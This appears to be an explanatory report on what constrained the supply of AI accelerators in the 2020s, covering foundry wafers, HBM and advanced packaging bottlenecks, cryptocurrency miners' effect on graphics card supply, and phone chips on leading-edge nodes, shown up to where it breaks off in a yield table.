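# What determined the supply of AI accelerators in the 2020s

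## How an AI accelerator is made and why output is slow to rise

An AI accelerator is a chip that quickly does the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but their many small processing units, which work in parallel, also suit AI and cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the GPUs in AI data centres, and AMD is its nearest rival. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are custom accelerators, which cloud companies design or commission chiefly for their own data centres.

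For much of the 2020s, buyers wanted more AI accelerators than the industry could deliver. Cryptocurrency miners, phone makers and cloud companies all used parts of the same supply chain, and the supply of accelerators depended heavily on which part ran short and which buyers had priority.

### From a design to a running machine

Nvidia and AMD do not own chip factories. Their engineers lay out a chip in specialised software and send the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Google and Amazon do the same with help from other companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists Broadcom as Google's long-standing partner and Marvell and Alchip among Amazon's.

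The foundry prints the circuits in layers onto a wafer, a silicon disc 12 inches across. Each wafer carries many copies of the chip, which the manufacturer later cuts apart into dies. Accelerator dies are large, so a wafer yields only dozens of usable ones. Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85 per cent of the dies on an advanced wafer typically pass testing.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC of Taiwan, by far the largest foundry, sells nodes called N7, N5, N3 and N2, after 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. The labels identify generations, not the size of every feature, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are made on N5-family nodes, while AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU use N3.

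The logic die, the part that computes, needs a constant supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a vertical stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. The stack sits right beside the processor, which gives the data a short, very wide path. The amount of HBM in each accelerator has risen from 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100 to 141 in its H200 and 288 in its B300.

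Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the memory stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer full of fine wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate, which connects the package to a circuit board. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections for a modern accelerator, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). When a package fails at this stage, the manufacturer also loses the logic and memory inside it.

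Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then mount the finished packages on boards and build them into servers, with networking and cooling. Finally, the servers need a data centre with a grid connection large enough to run them.

Most steps in making an AI accelerator have few capable suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared supplier concentration across many of these steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of every supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and United States agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

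| Step | Who dominates | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits (EUV lithography) | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Wafers at advanced nodes | TSMC, about 90% | at least 8,100, from TSMC's share alone |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100%; the largest has about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
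| Server assembly | Several contract manufacturers | no figure |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is about seven for cloud infrastructure, between two and three for HBM, and little more than one for packaging. The figure for advanced wafers comes from Epoch AI, and the others come from Akimitsu.

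TSMC's share is smaller in the usual industry ranking, which includes older and simpler chips. The market research firm TrendForce put it at a record 72.5 per cent of contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) lists the runners-up, Samsung and China's SMIC, at 5.9 and 5.4 per cent. Akimitsu also puts 92 per cent of leading-edge fabrication in Taiwan, but that figure comes from older research, and a TSMC factory in Arizona has been in volume production since late 2024.

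### The smallest input sets the total

An accelerator of a given design needs logic, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, and none of them can stand in for another. Output in any period therefore equals the smallest of the quantities that each input allows:

accelerators = the smallest of (wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per accelerator), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator) and (packaging slots).

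Whichever input gives the smallest number is the binding constraint. The figures in this example are invented and round.

| Input | Supply per month | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 10,000, with 30 good dies each | 1 die | 300,000 |
| HBM | 1,200,000 stacks | 6 stacks | 200,000 |
| Packaging | 150,000 slots | 1 slot | 150,000 |

The industry makes 150,000 accelerators a month. If the foundry doubled its wafer output, there would be enough logic for 600,000, but production would stay at 150,000 because packaging capacity is the limit. Doubling the memory supply as well would not change this. Doubling packaging capacity instead would raise production only to 200,000, because memory would then run out.

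The constraint can also shift without any factory opening or closing. If the next model of the chip carries 12 stacks of memory instead of 6, the same memory factories can supply only 100,000 accelerators, and output falls by a third from its original level. Total computing power may still rise if each new chip does enough extra work to outweigh the drop in number.

In real factories, some packages fail. If one in ten failed in the original example, the line would produce 135,000 working accelerators, and the failures would use up 15,000 good dies and 90,000 stacks of memory. Improving yield at the step that limits output therefore works like adding capacity there, and it usually takes less time than constructing a new building.

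Stockpiles can let accelerator output slightly exceed what the current supply of components would allow from month to month. A chip designer can buy memory ahead and use it later. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes much of this was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Over a year or more, the rate at which components are produced limits accelerator output.

The rule also explains why a company with about 90 per cent of a market would see a benefit in new competitors. According to the summary of TSMC's July 2026 analyst call in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), management said that packaging was still short and that competitors entering packaging would help TSMC's wafer business. A rival's packaging capacity lets TSMC sell wafers that it doesn't have the capacity to package itself.

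Akimitsu uses cost shares to explain why paying more cannot make up for a missing input. If an input accounts for 1 per cent of a product's cost, doubling its price adds about 1 per cent to that cost, which hardly anyone would notice, but without the input nobody can make the product at any price. His extreme example is gallium, which makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. China produces about 99 per cent of the metal. Similarly, an accelerator buyer with unlimited money still cannot turn spare wafers into finished chips without enough memory and packaging to match.

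### Weeks in the pipeline, years for a factory

Making an accelerator takes months even when every input is available. Epoch AI estimates that the logic is produced roughly 16 weeks before shipment and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The HBM must be available before packaging begins. An accelerator that ships on 31 December therefore contains logic from about 10 September and went into packaging in early November. A customer who decides in October that it needs more chips by Christmas can only compete for those already in production.

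These lags are modelling assumptions and vary with the chip and the starting point used. Elsewhere, Epoch AI counts about 10 weeks from the finished wafer, with a range of 8 to 14, and it has also used 12. These differences don't affect the argument, because expanding output takes years.

On its January 2026 earnings call, TSMC (2026) said a new factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build. It planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on capacity that year, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected this to add almost no output in 2026 and only a little in 2027; he was aiming for 2028 and 2029. In April he said a new fab then needs another one to two years to reach full production (TSMC, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei was answering a question about would-be competitors and had an interest in making the business sound difficult, but TSMC's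 own construction schedule is not much faster. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the October call, says TSMC had about 25 building projects under way. A 3-nanometre fab announced on that call will start volume production in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half later.

Until the new cleanrooms open, a foundry can still raise output in smaller ways. TSMC told analysts in April that it was converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre wafers, letting its N7, N5 and N3 lines support one another, and getting more wafers out of existing equipment. It also planned to close two old fabs that work with smaller wafers and use the space for advanced production. These measures add some capacity, though converting tools to one node reduces output at another. Packaging lines have expanded faster than wafer fabs. CoWoS capacity nearly doubled during 2025, according to analysts'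 estimates collected by Epoch AI.

Switching to another foundry does not shorten the wait by much. Wei estimated in January that a chip designer needs two or three years to make full use of a new advanced technology, and then another one or two to bring the product to volume production.

Chipmakers also have a financial reason to expand slowly. A fab costs billions whether or not it has orders, and its owner earns most when it runs full. Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, credited the company's high profits partly to high utilisation, which he linked to its "disciplined approach" to capacity. A supplier that builds too little loses some sales, but one that builds too much is left paying for a factory it can't fill. Wei said in January that investing on this scale without care would be "a big disaster".

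### Why a shortage looks like a queue

Supply within a given year is therefore close to fixed. It can grow, sometimes quickly, but how much it grows depends mostly on earlier investment. A jump in demand cannot add many chips that year, so most of its effects are on things other than output.

In a textbook market, the price would rise until demand matched supply. In the invented example, supply is 150,000 accelerators a month, and buyers might want 250,000 at the list price of $20,000. Raising the price to, say, $32,000 would cut demand to 150,000. If the seller raises it only to $25,000, some buyers willing to pay that price still go without, and someone has to decide which. The industry calls these decisions allocation. A buyer who gets a chip at $25,000 can resell it for up to $7,000 more, and outsiders can use that premium to estimate roughly how far the official price is below the one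 that would clear the market.

Sellers have reasons to charge less than the clearing price. They want to keep their customers through the next slump, and many prices are set by contract or in yearly negotiations. TSMC's account of its pricing fits this pattern. One analyst on the January call estimated that the company's average wafer price had risen by around 20 per cent for the second year running, partly because customers were moving to newer, more expensive nodes. Huang replied that price rises in the last few years had only covered the higher cost of tools, materials and labour. TSMC does not seem to have auctioned its wafers to the highest bidder, though its gross margin was still about 66 per cent in early 2026.

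Customers wanted more wafers than TSMC had. Any way of dividing them up, including in proportion to orders, favours some customers over others, even if TSMC does not "play favorites" while capacity is tight, as Wei insisted in April.

Proportional rationing in particular rewards buyers for exaggerating their orders. A buyer who expects to get half of its order has a reason to order twice what it needs, so order books overstate demand just when suppliers are deciding how much to build. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. He had spent three or four months directly asking the cloud companies, his customers' customers, and checking their finances, which convinced him that it was.

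### Produced, purchasable, rentable

"Available" accelerators can mean those that factories have produced, those that buyers can purchase, or those that users can rent time on. These three quantities often differ.

Some chips use up wafers, memory and packaging capacity but do not reach customers. When the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20, a GPU for the Chinese market, in April 2025, the company wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI estimates at about 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia held a further 700,000 or so H200s at the end of that year. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably meant to sell them in China once it had permission.

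Some accelerators are never sold and go straight into use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon received nearly 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025. Amazon makes Trainium mainly for its own data centres, as Google does the TPU, so that output did almost nothing for companies that wanted to own accelerators. Those companies could rent some of the chips by the hour through the two firms' clouds, but Amazon and Google decide how much capacity to offer. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, observes that the owner of a cloud platform can reserve scarce processors for itself, while new firms often still depend on infrastructure from a few incumbents.

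A chip also needs power before anyone can rent it. According to Akimitsu, a typical new generator in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two in 2008. Marciniak stresses that the problem is usually local. Around West London, where data centres had clustered along a motorway, the network became so congested that some housing developers heard in 2022 that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. In Ireland, data centres used 22 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024, and new ones must now provide generation or storage to match their maximum demand.

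At the start of 2026, the big cloud companies told C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, that the bottleneck was TSMC's silicon, not power, which they had begun arranging five or six years earlier. Customers have good reason to tell a supplier to build more, but these companies were paying for both the power and the chips and would have had little use for processors they could not switch on. A smaller company without a data center site might have answered differently.

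### What phones and graphics cards have in common with accelerators

Demand for one product can limit the supply of another to the extent that they share inputs. Phones and accelerators both use foundry capacity, but phones do not need HBM or CoWoS. TSMC makes the main processors of expensive phones on its most advanced lines, and in April 2026 it listed phones, AI chips, cars and connected devices among the users of its 3-nanometre wafers, which were by then in short supply. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI and other uses, accounted for 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones for 21 per cent, according to Market Business News.

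Wafers therefore limit output differently from the other two inputs. Nearly all HBM and advanced packaging already goes into AI chips, so a designer who wants more has to divert it from other AI chips or wait for new capacity. AI chips used only about a tenth of advanced wafers in 2025, and Epoch AI argues that designers could have increased that share by outbidding other customers. The supply of wafers for accelerators can rise without any increase in total wafer output, as long as phone and computer makers can be priced out.

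Accelerators also compete with phones for memory production. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM and most of the ordinary DRAM in phones and computers, so factory space used for one is unavailable for the other. HBM takes up foundry capacity too, because each stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that may be made on a 3-nanometre line.

Graphics cards, the plug-in boards bought by gamers and, later, miners, share only some inputs with accelerators. Nvidia and AMD design chips for both, and both need foundry wafers, although not always from the same node or foundry. Almost all graphics cards use DRAM that is cheaper than HBM and sits around the processor on an ordinary circuit board. A card sold to a miner therefore used foundry wafers and graphics memory, but it didn't take HBM or packaging capacity from data-centre accelerators.

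## Cryptocurrency miners and the graphics card shortage, 2017 to 2022

Cryptocurrency miners bought graphics cards in two waves, in 2017 and early 2018 and again from late 2020 to early 2022. Each wave followed a steep rise in the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Gamers blamed the miners for shortages, and university researchers who used the same cards for AI faced the same prices as gamers. Estimates of how many cards the miners bought differ widely, partly because people have quoted them as shares of the wrong total.

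### Why Ethereum miners used graphics cards

A cryptocurrency has no bank to keep its accounts, so its users need a way to decide who adds the next batch of transactions, called a block. Under proof of work, computers compete to add each block by guessing. For each guess, or hash, a computer runs the block's data and a trial number through a scrambling function. The first computer to get a result below a set threshold adds the block, and its owner, called a miner, receives new coins. Nobody knows a better method than trial and error, so a miner's share of the coins roughly matches its share of all the guesses.

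*Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) describes how Ethereum's software made the puzzle harder whenever miners added computing power, which kept the pace at about one block every 13 seconds. Extra machines therefore did not produce extra coins, and if the number of cards doubled, each card earned half as much.

Bitcoin's mining puzzle needs arithmetic and very little memory, so engineers could build it directly into dedicated chips called ASICs. These chips have displaced graphics cards in Bitcoin mining since about 2013, according to earlier research that *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) relies on. The designers of some later currencies chose puzzles that depend on memory to try to keep dedicated chips out, so that more people could take part, according to *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023).

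Ethereum's version was called Ethash. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) describes how it works. The card keeps a table of about 4 gigabytes in its memory. It scrambles the block's data with a trial number, uses the result to pick a place in the table, and mixes in the data stored there. It repeats this lookup 64 times, shrinks the result to 32 bytes and compares it with the threshold.

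Each guess requires 64 lookups of 128 bytes, so it moves 8,192 bytes. The memory of the CMP 170HX, a mining card that Nvidia released in 2021, can move 1,493 gigabytes a second, enough for about 182 million guesses a second. Xing lists the card's actual speed as 164 million a second, or 90 per cent of that ceiling, so a faster processor would have made little difference. Graphics cards already had fast memory at a consumer price, and a dedicated chip would have needed similar memory to keep up. A few companies sold Ethereum ASICs, but McDonald found that most Ethereum mining took place on graphics cards.

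Ethereum miners earned $18 billion in 2021, more than the $17 billion that Bitcoin miners earned, according to K33's *Ethereum miners are not looking forward to the merge* (2022).

### What a miner would pay for a card

A gamer's limit depends on taste and income. A miner's is a sum:

highest price = (daily coin revenue − daily electricity cost) × days of use.

On 2 September 2021, according to Wilson, an RTX 3080, one of Nvidia's better gaming cards, made 98 million guesses a second and earned $11.75 a day. McDonald calculated that Hut 8, a mining company, got about 0.4 million guesses a second per watt from the cards it bought that year. At that rate, an RTX 3080 would use 5.9 kilowatt-hours a day. Peddie wrote in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales* that Inner Mongolia had some of the world's cheapest power, at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running the card there would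 cost 23 cents a day in electricity.

Ethereum's developers planned to abolish mining and then expected to do so in the first half of 2022, so a cautious miner might have counted on 180 more days of income, to 1 March. At $11.52 a day, the most that miner could pay for the card was about $2,070. The card's list price was $699, and it had resold for an average of $1,661 over the summer, so the miner could pay a reseller more than twice the list price and still make a profit.

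If ether had lost half its value, the limit would have fallen to about $1,020. The miner would no longer have paid resellers' prices, though the card would still have been a bargain at list price. The price of electricity mattered much less. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, five times the Inner Mongolian rate, the limit would have been about $1,900.

The sum leaves out the card's resale value, which raised the limit. It also leaves out the cards other miners were adding, which lowered the limit by reducing everyone's future earnings.

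Wilson tested the link between coin and card prices using 90 days of resale data from StockX, an online marketplace for unused goods. A 1 per cent rise in the price of ether was associated with a rise of 0.22 per cent in the price of the RTX 3080 and 0.19 per cent in that of the RTX 3060 Ti. The prices of the RTX 3070 and 3090 had no significant link to ether's. These cards cost more per mining guess, and Wilson argues that the buyers who set their prices wanted them for something other than mining. Even for the RTX 3080, ether explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in daily price changes. The test used daily changes, so it would miss miners who took weeks to react and probably understates the effect of a long boom.

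### The 2017 boom and the SEC's case against Nvidia

The price of ether rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later. The best record of how this affected Nvidia's sales is *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies listed in the United States tell their investors.

Nvidia's gaming revenue grew by 52 per cent year on year in the second quarter of its 2018 financial year and by 25 per cent in the third. Its sales staff, especially in China, reported that miners accounted for much of the new demand. Managers wanted to sell to miners while protecting the supply for gamers, so they launched a separate line of processors for large mining operations.

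In quarterly reports filed in August and November 2017, Nvidia told investors that mining had contributed significantly to sales in the division that included those processors. It did not disclose that mining was also a significant factor in the growth of gaming revenue, although it had information indicating this. According to the SEC, the partial disclosure made the omission worse because it gave the impression that gaming had grown without much help from miners. Investors cared about the difference because a collapse in ether's price could eliminate that revenue. Nvidia disclosed the effect on gaming in its annual report in February 2018. In May 2022 it agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

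The order gives no number of cards. Nvidia could not track which gaming cards went to miners, and its staff estimated the effect using various assumptions. Peddie (2018), in *Crypto-Mining's Impact on PC Sales*, estimated that miners bought 2.23 million cards in 2017, all midrange or high-end. Reported sales of mining processors therefore covered only part of what miners bought, both then and in the next boom.

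### How many cards miners bought from 2020 to 2022

Jon Peddie, whose firm Jon Peddie Research has counted graphics cards since the 1980s, estimated in 2021 that miners and speculators took about 25 per cent of the cards shipped in the first quarter of that year, or roughly 700,000 cards worth about $500 million. He based the estimate on the attach rate, the ratio of graphics cards sold to PCs sold, which had dropped to 25 per cent and then jumped to 50 per cent. Miners buy cards without buying PCs, so he attributed the excess over the normal trend to them.

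If 700,000 boards were 25 per cent of the total, the total would be 2.8 million. But the same firm counted 11.8 million boards in that quarter, according to Dow's *Graphic Add-In Board shipments Lift-off in Q1'2021*, and 700,000 is 6 per cent of that. The 25 per cent most likely refers only to midrange and high-end desktop boards, the segments Peddie says he plotted. Dexter's *Cryptominers grabbed 25% of all GPUs at the start of 2021* took it as a share of all GPUs. The industry shipped 119 million GPUs in the quarter, including those built into ordinary processors, according to Display Daily's *GPU shipments soar in Q1 year over year*, and 700,000 is 0.6 per cent of that.

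Peddie only partly acknowledges another weakness of the method. He says the shortage of parts made his model less precise than in 2017. However, Dow's figures for the whole market show board shipments rising by 7.1 per cent from the previous quarter while desktop processor shipments fell by 23.1 per cent. Boards per PC therefore rose by about 39 per cent, mostly because fewer PCs were sold. The model would count a gamer who put a new card in an old PC during lockdown as a miner, and it misses anyone who bought a gaming PC and mined with it overnight.

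Kiffer and colleagues give a second estimate, that Ethereum miners bought at least 10 per cent of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022. This estimate originated in *Ethereum Mining Is Going Away, and Miners Are Not Happy* (Kharif and Pan, 2022), which reported an estimate by Bitpro Consulting, a dealer in used cards, that Ethereum miners had spent about $15 billion on GPUs. Kharif and Pan gave no time period and no share of the market.

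Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* supplied both. It assigned the spending to the previous 18 months and divided it by an average card price of $1,056, which gives 14.2 million cards. Card makers had shipped 73.55 million desktop GPUs in that time, so the miners' share was 19 per cent. The article then roughly halved this to "about 10%", because about half of all separate GPUs go into laptops. The "at least" came later, and the calculation doesn't support it. If miners had spent some of the $15 billion before October 2020, the share would be lower.

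Other estimates of miners' spending on GPUs vary by a factor of five. A Bloomberg figure in PYMNTS's *Crypto Mining Market Pullback Hits Nvidia, Others* puts their purchases since the start of 2021 at more than $3 billion. Hashrate Index valued the GPUs mining Ethereum at $7.19 billion in 2022, after card prices had fallen by about 60 per cent in a year. At the prices miners originally paid, those GPUs could have cost $15 billion. Ethereum miners earned $18 billion in 2021, so they could have afforded that, though it would have taken a large part of their income.

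The network's speed is a check that does not depend on prices. It was 643 trillion guesses a second on 20 May 2021, according to McDonald. Kiffer and colleagues put it at 874 trillion in September 2022, 18.6 per cent below its peak a few months earlier, so the peak was about 1,070 trillion. Miners would have needed about 7 million cards as fast as an RTX 3060 Ti to supply the increase from May 2021 to the peak. The real number of new cards could be higher, because many were slower, or lower, because some of the increase came from ASICs and from old cards that miners switched back on.

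| Basis of the estimate | Period | Cards bought for mining | Desktop boards shipped | Miners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards sold per PC (Peddie) | January to March 2021 | 0.7 million | 11.8 million | 6% |
| Growth in the network's speed | May 2021 to spring 2022 | about 7 million | 49 million in 2021 | about 15% |
| Money spent (Tom's Hardware) | October 2020 to March 2022 | 14.2 million | 73.6 million | 19% |

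A reasonable estimate is that miners bought between 6 and 19 per cent of desktop boards, with the upper half of that range more likely because Peddie's model leaves out casual miners. They certainly bought a larger share of the fast cards that gamers and researchers wanted, since they had little use for the cheapest ones.

### Mining, the pandemic and missing parts

The shortage arose because demand grew faster than supply. Dow reports that board shipments in the first quarter of 2021 were 24.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, so a fall in production was not the cause. He attributes the demand to people working from home and playing more games during the lockdowns, as well as to mining. Nvidia and AMD had also both released strong new cards in late 2020.

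Shortages of capacitors and substrates then kept the industry from catching up, and desktop board shipments fell by 2.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2021, according to GfxSpeak's *Q2 GPU shipments soar year-to-year*. Peddie found that the prices of some components had risen by as much as 70 per cent since January. A wider shortage of foundry capacity affected many other kinds of chip at the same time.

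Resellers made the shortage more visible by using software to watch online shops, buy cards as soon as they appeared and relist them on eBay. In mid-2021 the newest cards resold for 2 to 3.5 times their list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021). Best Buy, an American retailer, responded by selling cards only in its stores, one to a customer. But the resellers' profit depended on the shortage and on demand from miners and gamers.

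Mining could explain anything from about half of the price rise to nearly all of it, depending on how ordinary buyers responded to higher prices. Suppose miners took a quarter of the better cards, as Peddie estimated, and left three-quarters for everyone else. If ordinary buyers cut their purchases by 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price, the price would have to rise by about 78 per cent to bring their demand down to the remaining supply. If they cut purchases by only 0.25 per cent, it would have to more than triple. Either response is plausible for people stuck at home, so we cannot tell from estimates of the miners' share alone how much mining raised prices.

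The timing suggests that mining mattered a lot. The price of the AMD RX 590, a 2018 card, rose from $450 to $850 after November 2020, according to *Green NFTs* (2022), as ether climbed sharply. Card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022 as miners' demand declined, according to The Block's *A look at the trends driving down GPU prices*. By June they had more than halved, and ether was down about 70 per cent for the year. But pandemic demand was fading over the same months, so the fall in prices does not isolate the effect of mining either.

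### Speed limits and mining cards

Nvidia tried to separate its gaming and mining customers by making its gaming cards worse at mining and offering miners a separate product.

Nvidia first limited the speed of Ethereum mining on the RTX 3060, in early 2021. In May, it said on its *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call* that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would mine Ethereum at half speed. It expected this to get more cards to gamers at better prices. AMD set no limit and did not object to customers mining on its cards.

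A limiter that worked perfectly could have stopped miners from outbidding gamers on the resale market, but miners would still have had a reason to buy cards at list price in shops. Halving a card's mining speed halves its revenue, just as halving the price of ether would. In the September 2021 example, a limited RTX 3080 was still worth about $1,020 to a miner and listed at $699.

Early on, Nvidia accidentally released driver software without the limiter, and miners shared it, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Ethereum*. Miners later found ways around the limit on other cards too. Tom's Hardware found cards still sold out everywhere in mid-2021, and TechPowerUp attributes the eventual easing of the shortage to the crash in coin prices and the end of Ethereum mining in September 2022.

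In February 2021, Nvidia announced a separate product for miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a card with no display outputs. Nvidia said that the CMP's chips did not meet the standard for gaming cards, so selling them to miners did not reduce the supply for gamers. This may have been true of the chips, but each card also needed memory and other parts, some of which were scarce.

Nvidia sold $155 million of CMPs in the quarter that ended in early May 2021, the first of its 2022 financial year. It forecast $400 million for the second quarter but sold $266 million, as Blockworks reported. Sales then fell to $105 million in the third quarter and $24 million in the fourth, for a total of $550 million that year. Nvidia's gaming revenue was $2.76 billion in the first quarter alone, according to a company filing (Nvidia, 2021).

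CMP cards did not draw large numbers of miners away from gaming cards. McDonald estimated that the first $526 million of sales provided 28 trillion guesses a second, about 4 per cent of the network's speed in May 2021. One obstacle was price. Xing puts the CMP 170HX at $4,000 to $5,000, or about $27 per million guesses a second, compared with about $17 for an RTX 3080, even from a reseller. Miners who quit might also be able to sell an RTX 3080 to a gamer, but a CMP card could not be connected to a monitor.

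Nvidia was more open about mining than it had been in 2017. In its first-quarter results, quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Delivers Astonishing Gaming Growth*, it said that gaming had also benefited from mining, although it was "hard to determine to what extent".

### How much supply mining took from AI

Ordinary graphics cards need neither HBM nor advanced packaging, so foundry wafers were the main input that miners could have taken from AI accelerators. Nvidia's RTX 30 series, which used GDDR6 or GDDR6X memory, did not compete for wafers with the A100, Nvidia's main AI accelerator in 2021. Samsung made the RTX 30 processors on an 8-nanometre process, while TSMC made the A100 on its N7 lines.

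AMD's cards overlapped more with accelerators in manufacturing, because TSMC made the chips for the RX 6000 series on its N7 node. The wafers used for cards that AMD sold to miners could in principle have gone to accelerators. But without demand from miners, AMD might well have used those wafers for its processors and game console chips, which TSMC made on the same node.

The CMP 170HX is the one clear case of a mining card competing directly with AI accelerators for supply. Nvidia built it on the GA100, the same chip design as the A100. Each card used a very large chip made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, 8 gigabytes of HBM2e in several stacks, and packaging capacity.

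Nvidia did not publish sales by model, so Xing estimated the number of 170HX cards sold by assuming that they brought in 10, 15 or 30 per cent of the year's CMP revenue at $4,500 each. This gives about 12,000, 18,000 or 37,000 cards. The percentages are guesses, and the highest looks too high. The card came out in the third quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's CMP revenue from August 2021 to January 2022 was $129 million. At $4,500 each, that is about 29,000 cards, even if Nvidia sold no other mining model. Nvidia may have charged less than the market price, in which case it could have sold somewhat more.

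About 60 chips of 826 square millimetres fit on a 12-inch wafer, so Xing's range amounts to roughly 200 to 600 wafers. The loss to AI was probably smaller still, because the 170HX uses 70 of the chip's processing blocks and the A100 uses 108, so Nvidia could have used chips with too many defects for an A100. If it did, the mining cards took some memory and packaging from AI customers but hardly any usable chips. If every card had instead used a chip good enough for an A100, the loss would have been one A100 per card, or a few tens of thousands at most.

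Nvidia's data-centre sales rose 79 per cent in the quarter when CMPs first went on sale, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia's Q1 FY22 results*, although much of the increase came from Mellanox, a networking company Nvidia had bought.

### University laboratories

Many academic researchers did their AI work on gaming cards, so they competed directly with miners to buy them. George (2020), in *Literature Review and Implementation Overview*, describes a cluster that Regis University in Denver built from consumer hardware for research and teaching. Nvidia's licence terms restrict the use of such cards in data centres, but according to George the restriction did not seem to apply to academic settings.

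Later surveys show how common this was. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The RTX 3090 was among their most popular GPUs, and a typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 62 per cent of 229 natural language processing researchers had access to fewer than eight GPUs.

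The resale prices of 2021 were a serious problem for a group like this. Four RTX 3090s cost about $6,000 at list price and $9,200 on StockX that summer, so a laboratory with $6,000 could buy only two from resellers instead of four. Data-centre hardware was an expensive alternative. At 2024 prices, an RTX 3090 cost $1,300 and an A100 cost $19,000, and the RTX 3090 did about three times as much AI arithmetic per dollar. Both surveys came after the shortage, so they show how many researchers were exposed to it but not how much work they lost or delayed.

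A mining rush in 2026 was measured more closely. Pearl is a cryptocurrency whose miners multiply large matrices, the main operation in AI models, and its promoters said that mining it would also do useful AI work. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) found that the main mining program used random numbers as input and appeared to contain no code for running AI models. After its release in May 2026, the share of budget GPUs in use on Vast.ai, a rental marketplace, rose from 57 to 94 per cent, and their rental price rose by 38 per cent in two weeks. A researcher's bill for 100 hours a month rose from $15 to $21.

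Some of that increase would have happened anyway. Rental prices for data-centre GPUs, which far fewer people used to mine Pearl, rose by about 15 per cent in the same period. Basu subtracted this and attributed the remaining 23 percentage points to mining. This assumes that, without mining, prices for both kinds of GPU would have followed the same trend. His estimate may also be a little low, because some miners rented data-centre chips, which pushed up the price he used for comparison.

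The rush quickly weakened. An RTX 5090's daily mining revenue halved to $17.19 as more miners joined, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026).

Pearl's arithmetic suits data-centre accelerators much better than Ethereum's memory lookups did, but only about 4 per cent of the machines Basu examined seemed to have such an accelerator. Rental prices partly explain this. When the coin peaked at $1.70 in late May, an H100 could mine about $3.65 worth of it an hour. That was more than the cheapest H100 rentals on Vast.ai, at around $1.50 an hour, but less than the median offer of $4.18.

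## Phone chips and the most advanced production lines, 2019 to 2022

Phone makers competed with AI accelerator makers more directly than miners did. They bought wafers on the same TSMC nodes, usually starting a year or two earlier.

### Why phone processors come first

A new process node starts out with many defects, such as stray particles and printing faults. The simplest model of yield, the share of chips that work, assumes that defects fall at random and that a single one ruins a chip:

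yield = e^(−area × defect density).

Here e is about 2.718, area is in square centimetres, and defect density is the average number of defects per square centimetre. A phone processor covers about 1 cm² and a large accelerator about 8 cm², so a 12-inch wafer has room for roughly 640 phone processors or 65 large accelerators.

| Defects per cm² | Phone chips that work | Good phone chips per wafer | Accelerators that work | Good accelerators per wafer |
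|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | about 390 | 2% | about 1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | about 580 | 45% | about 29 |

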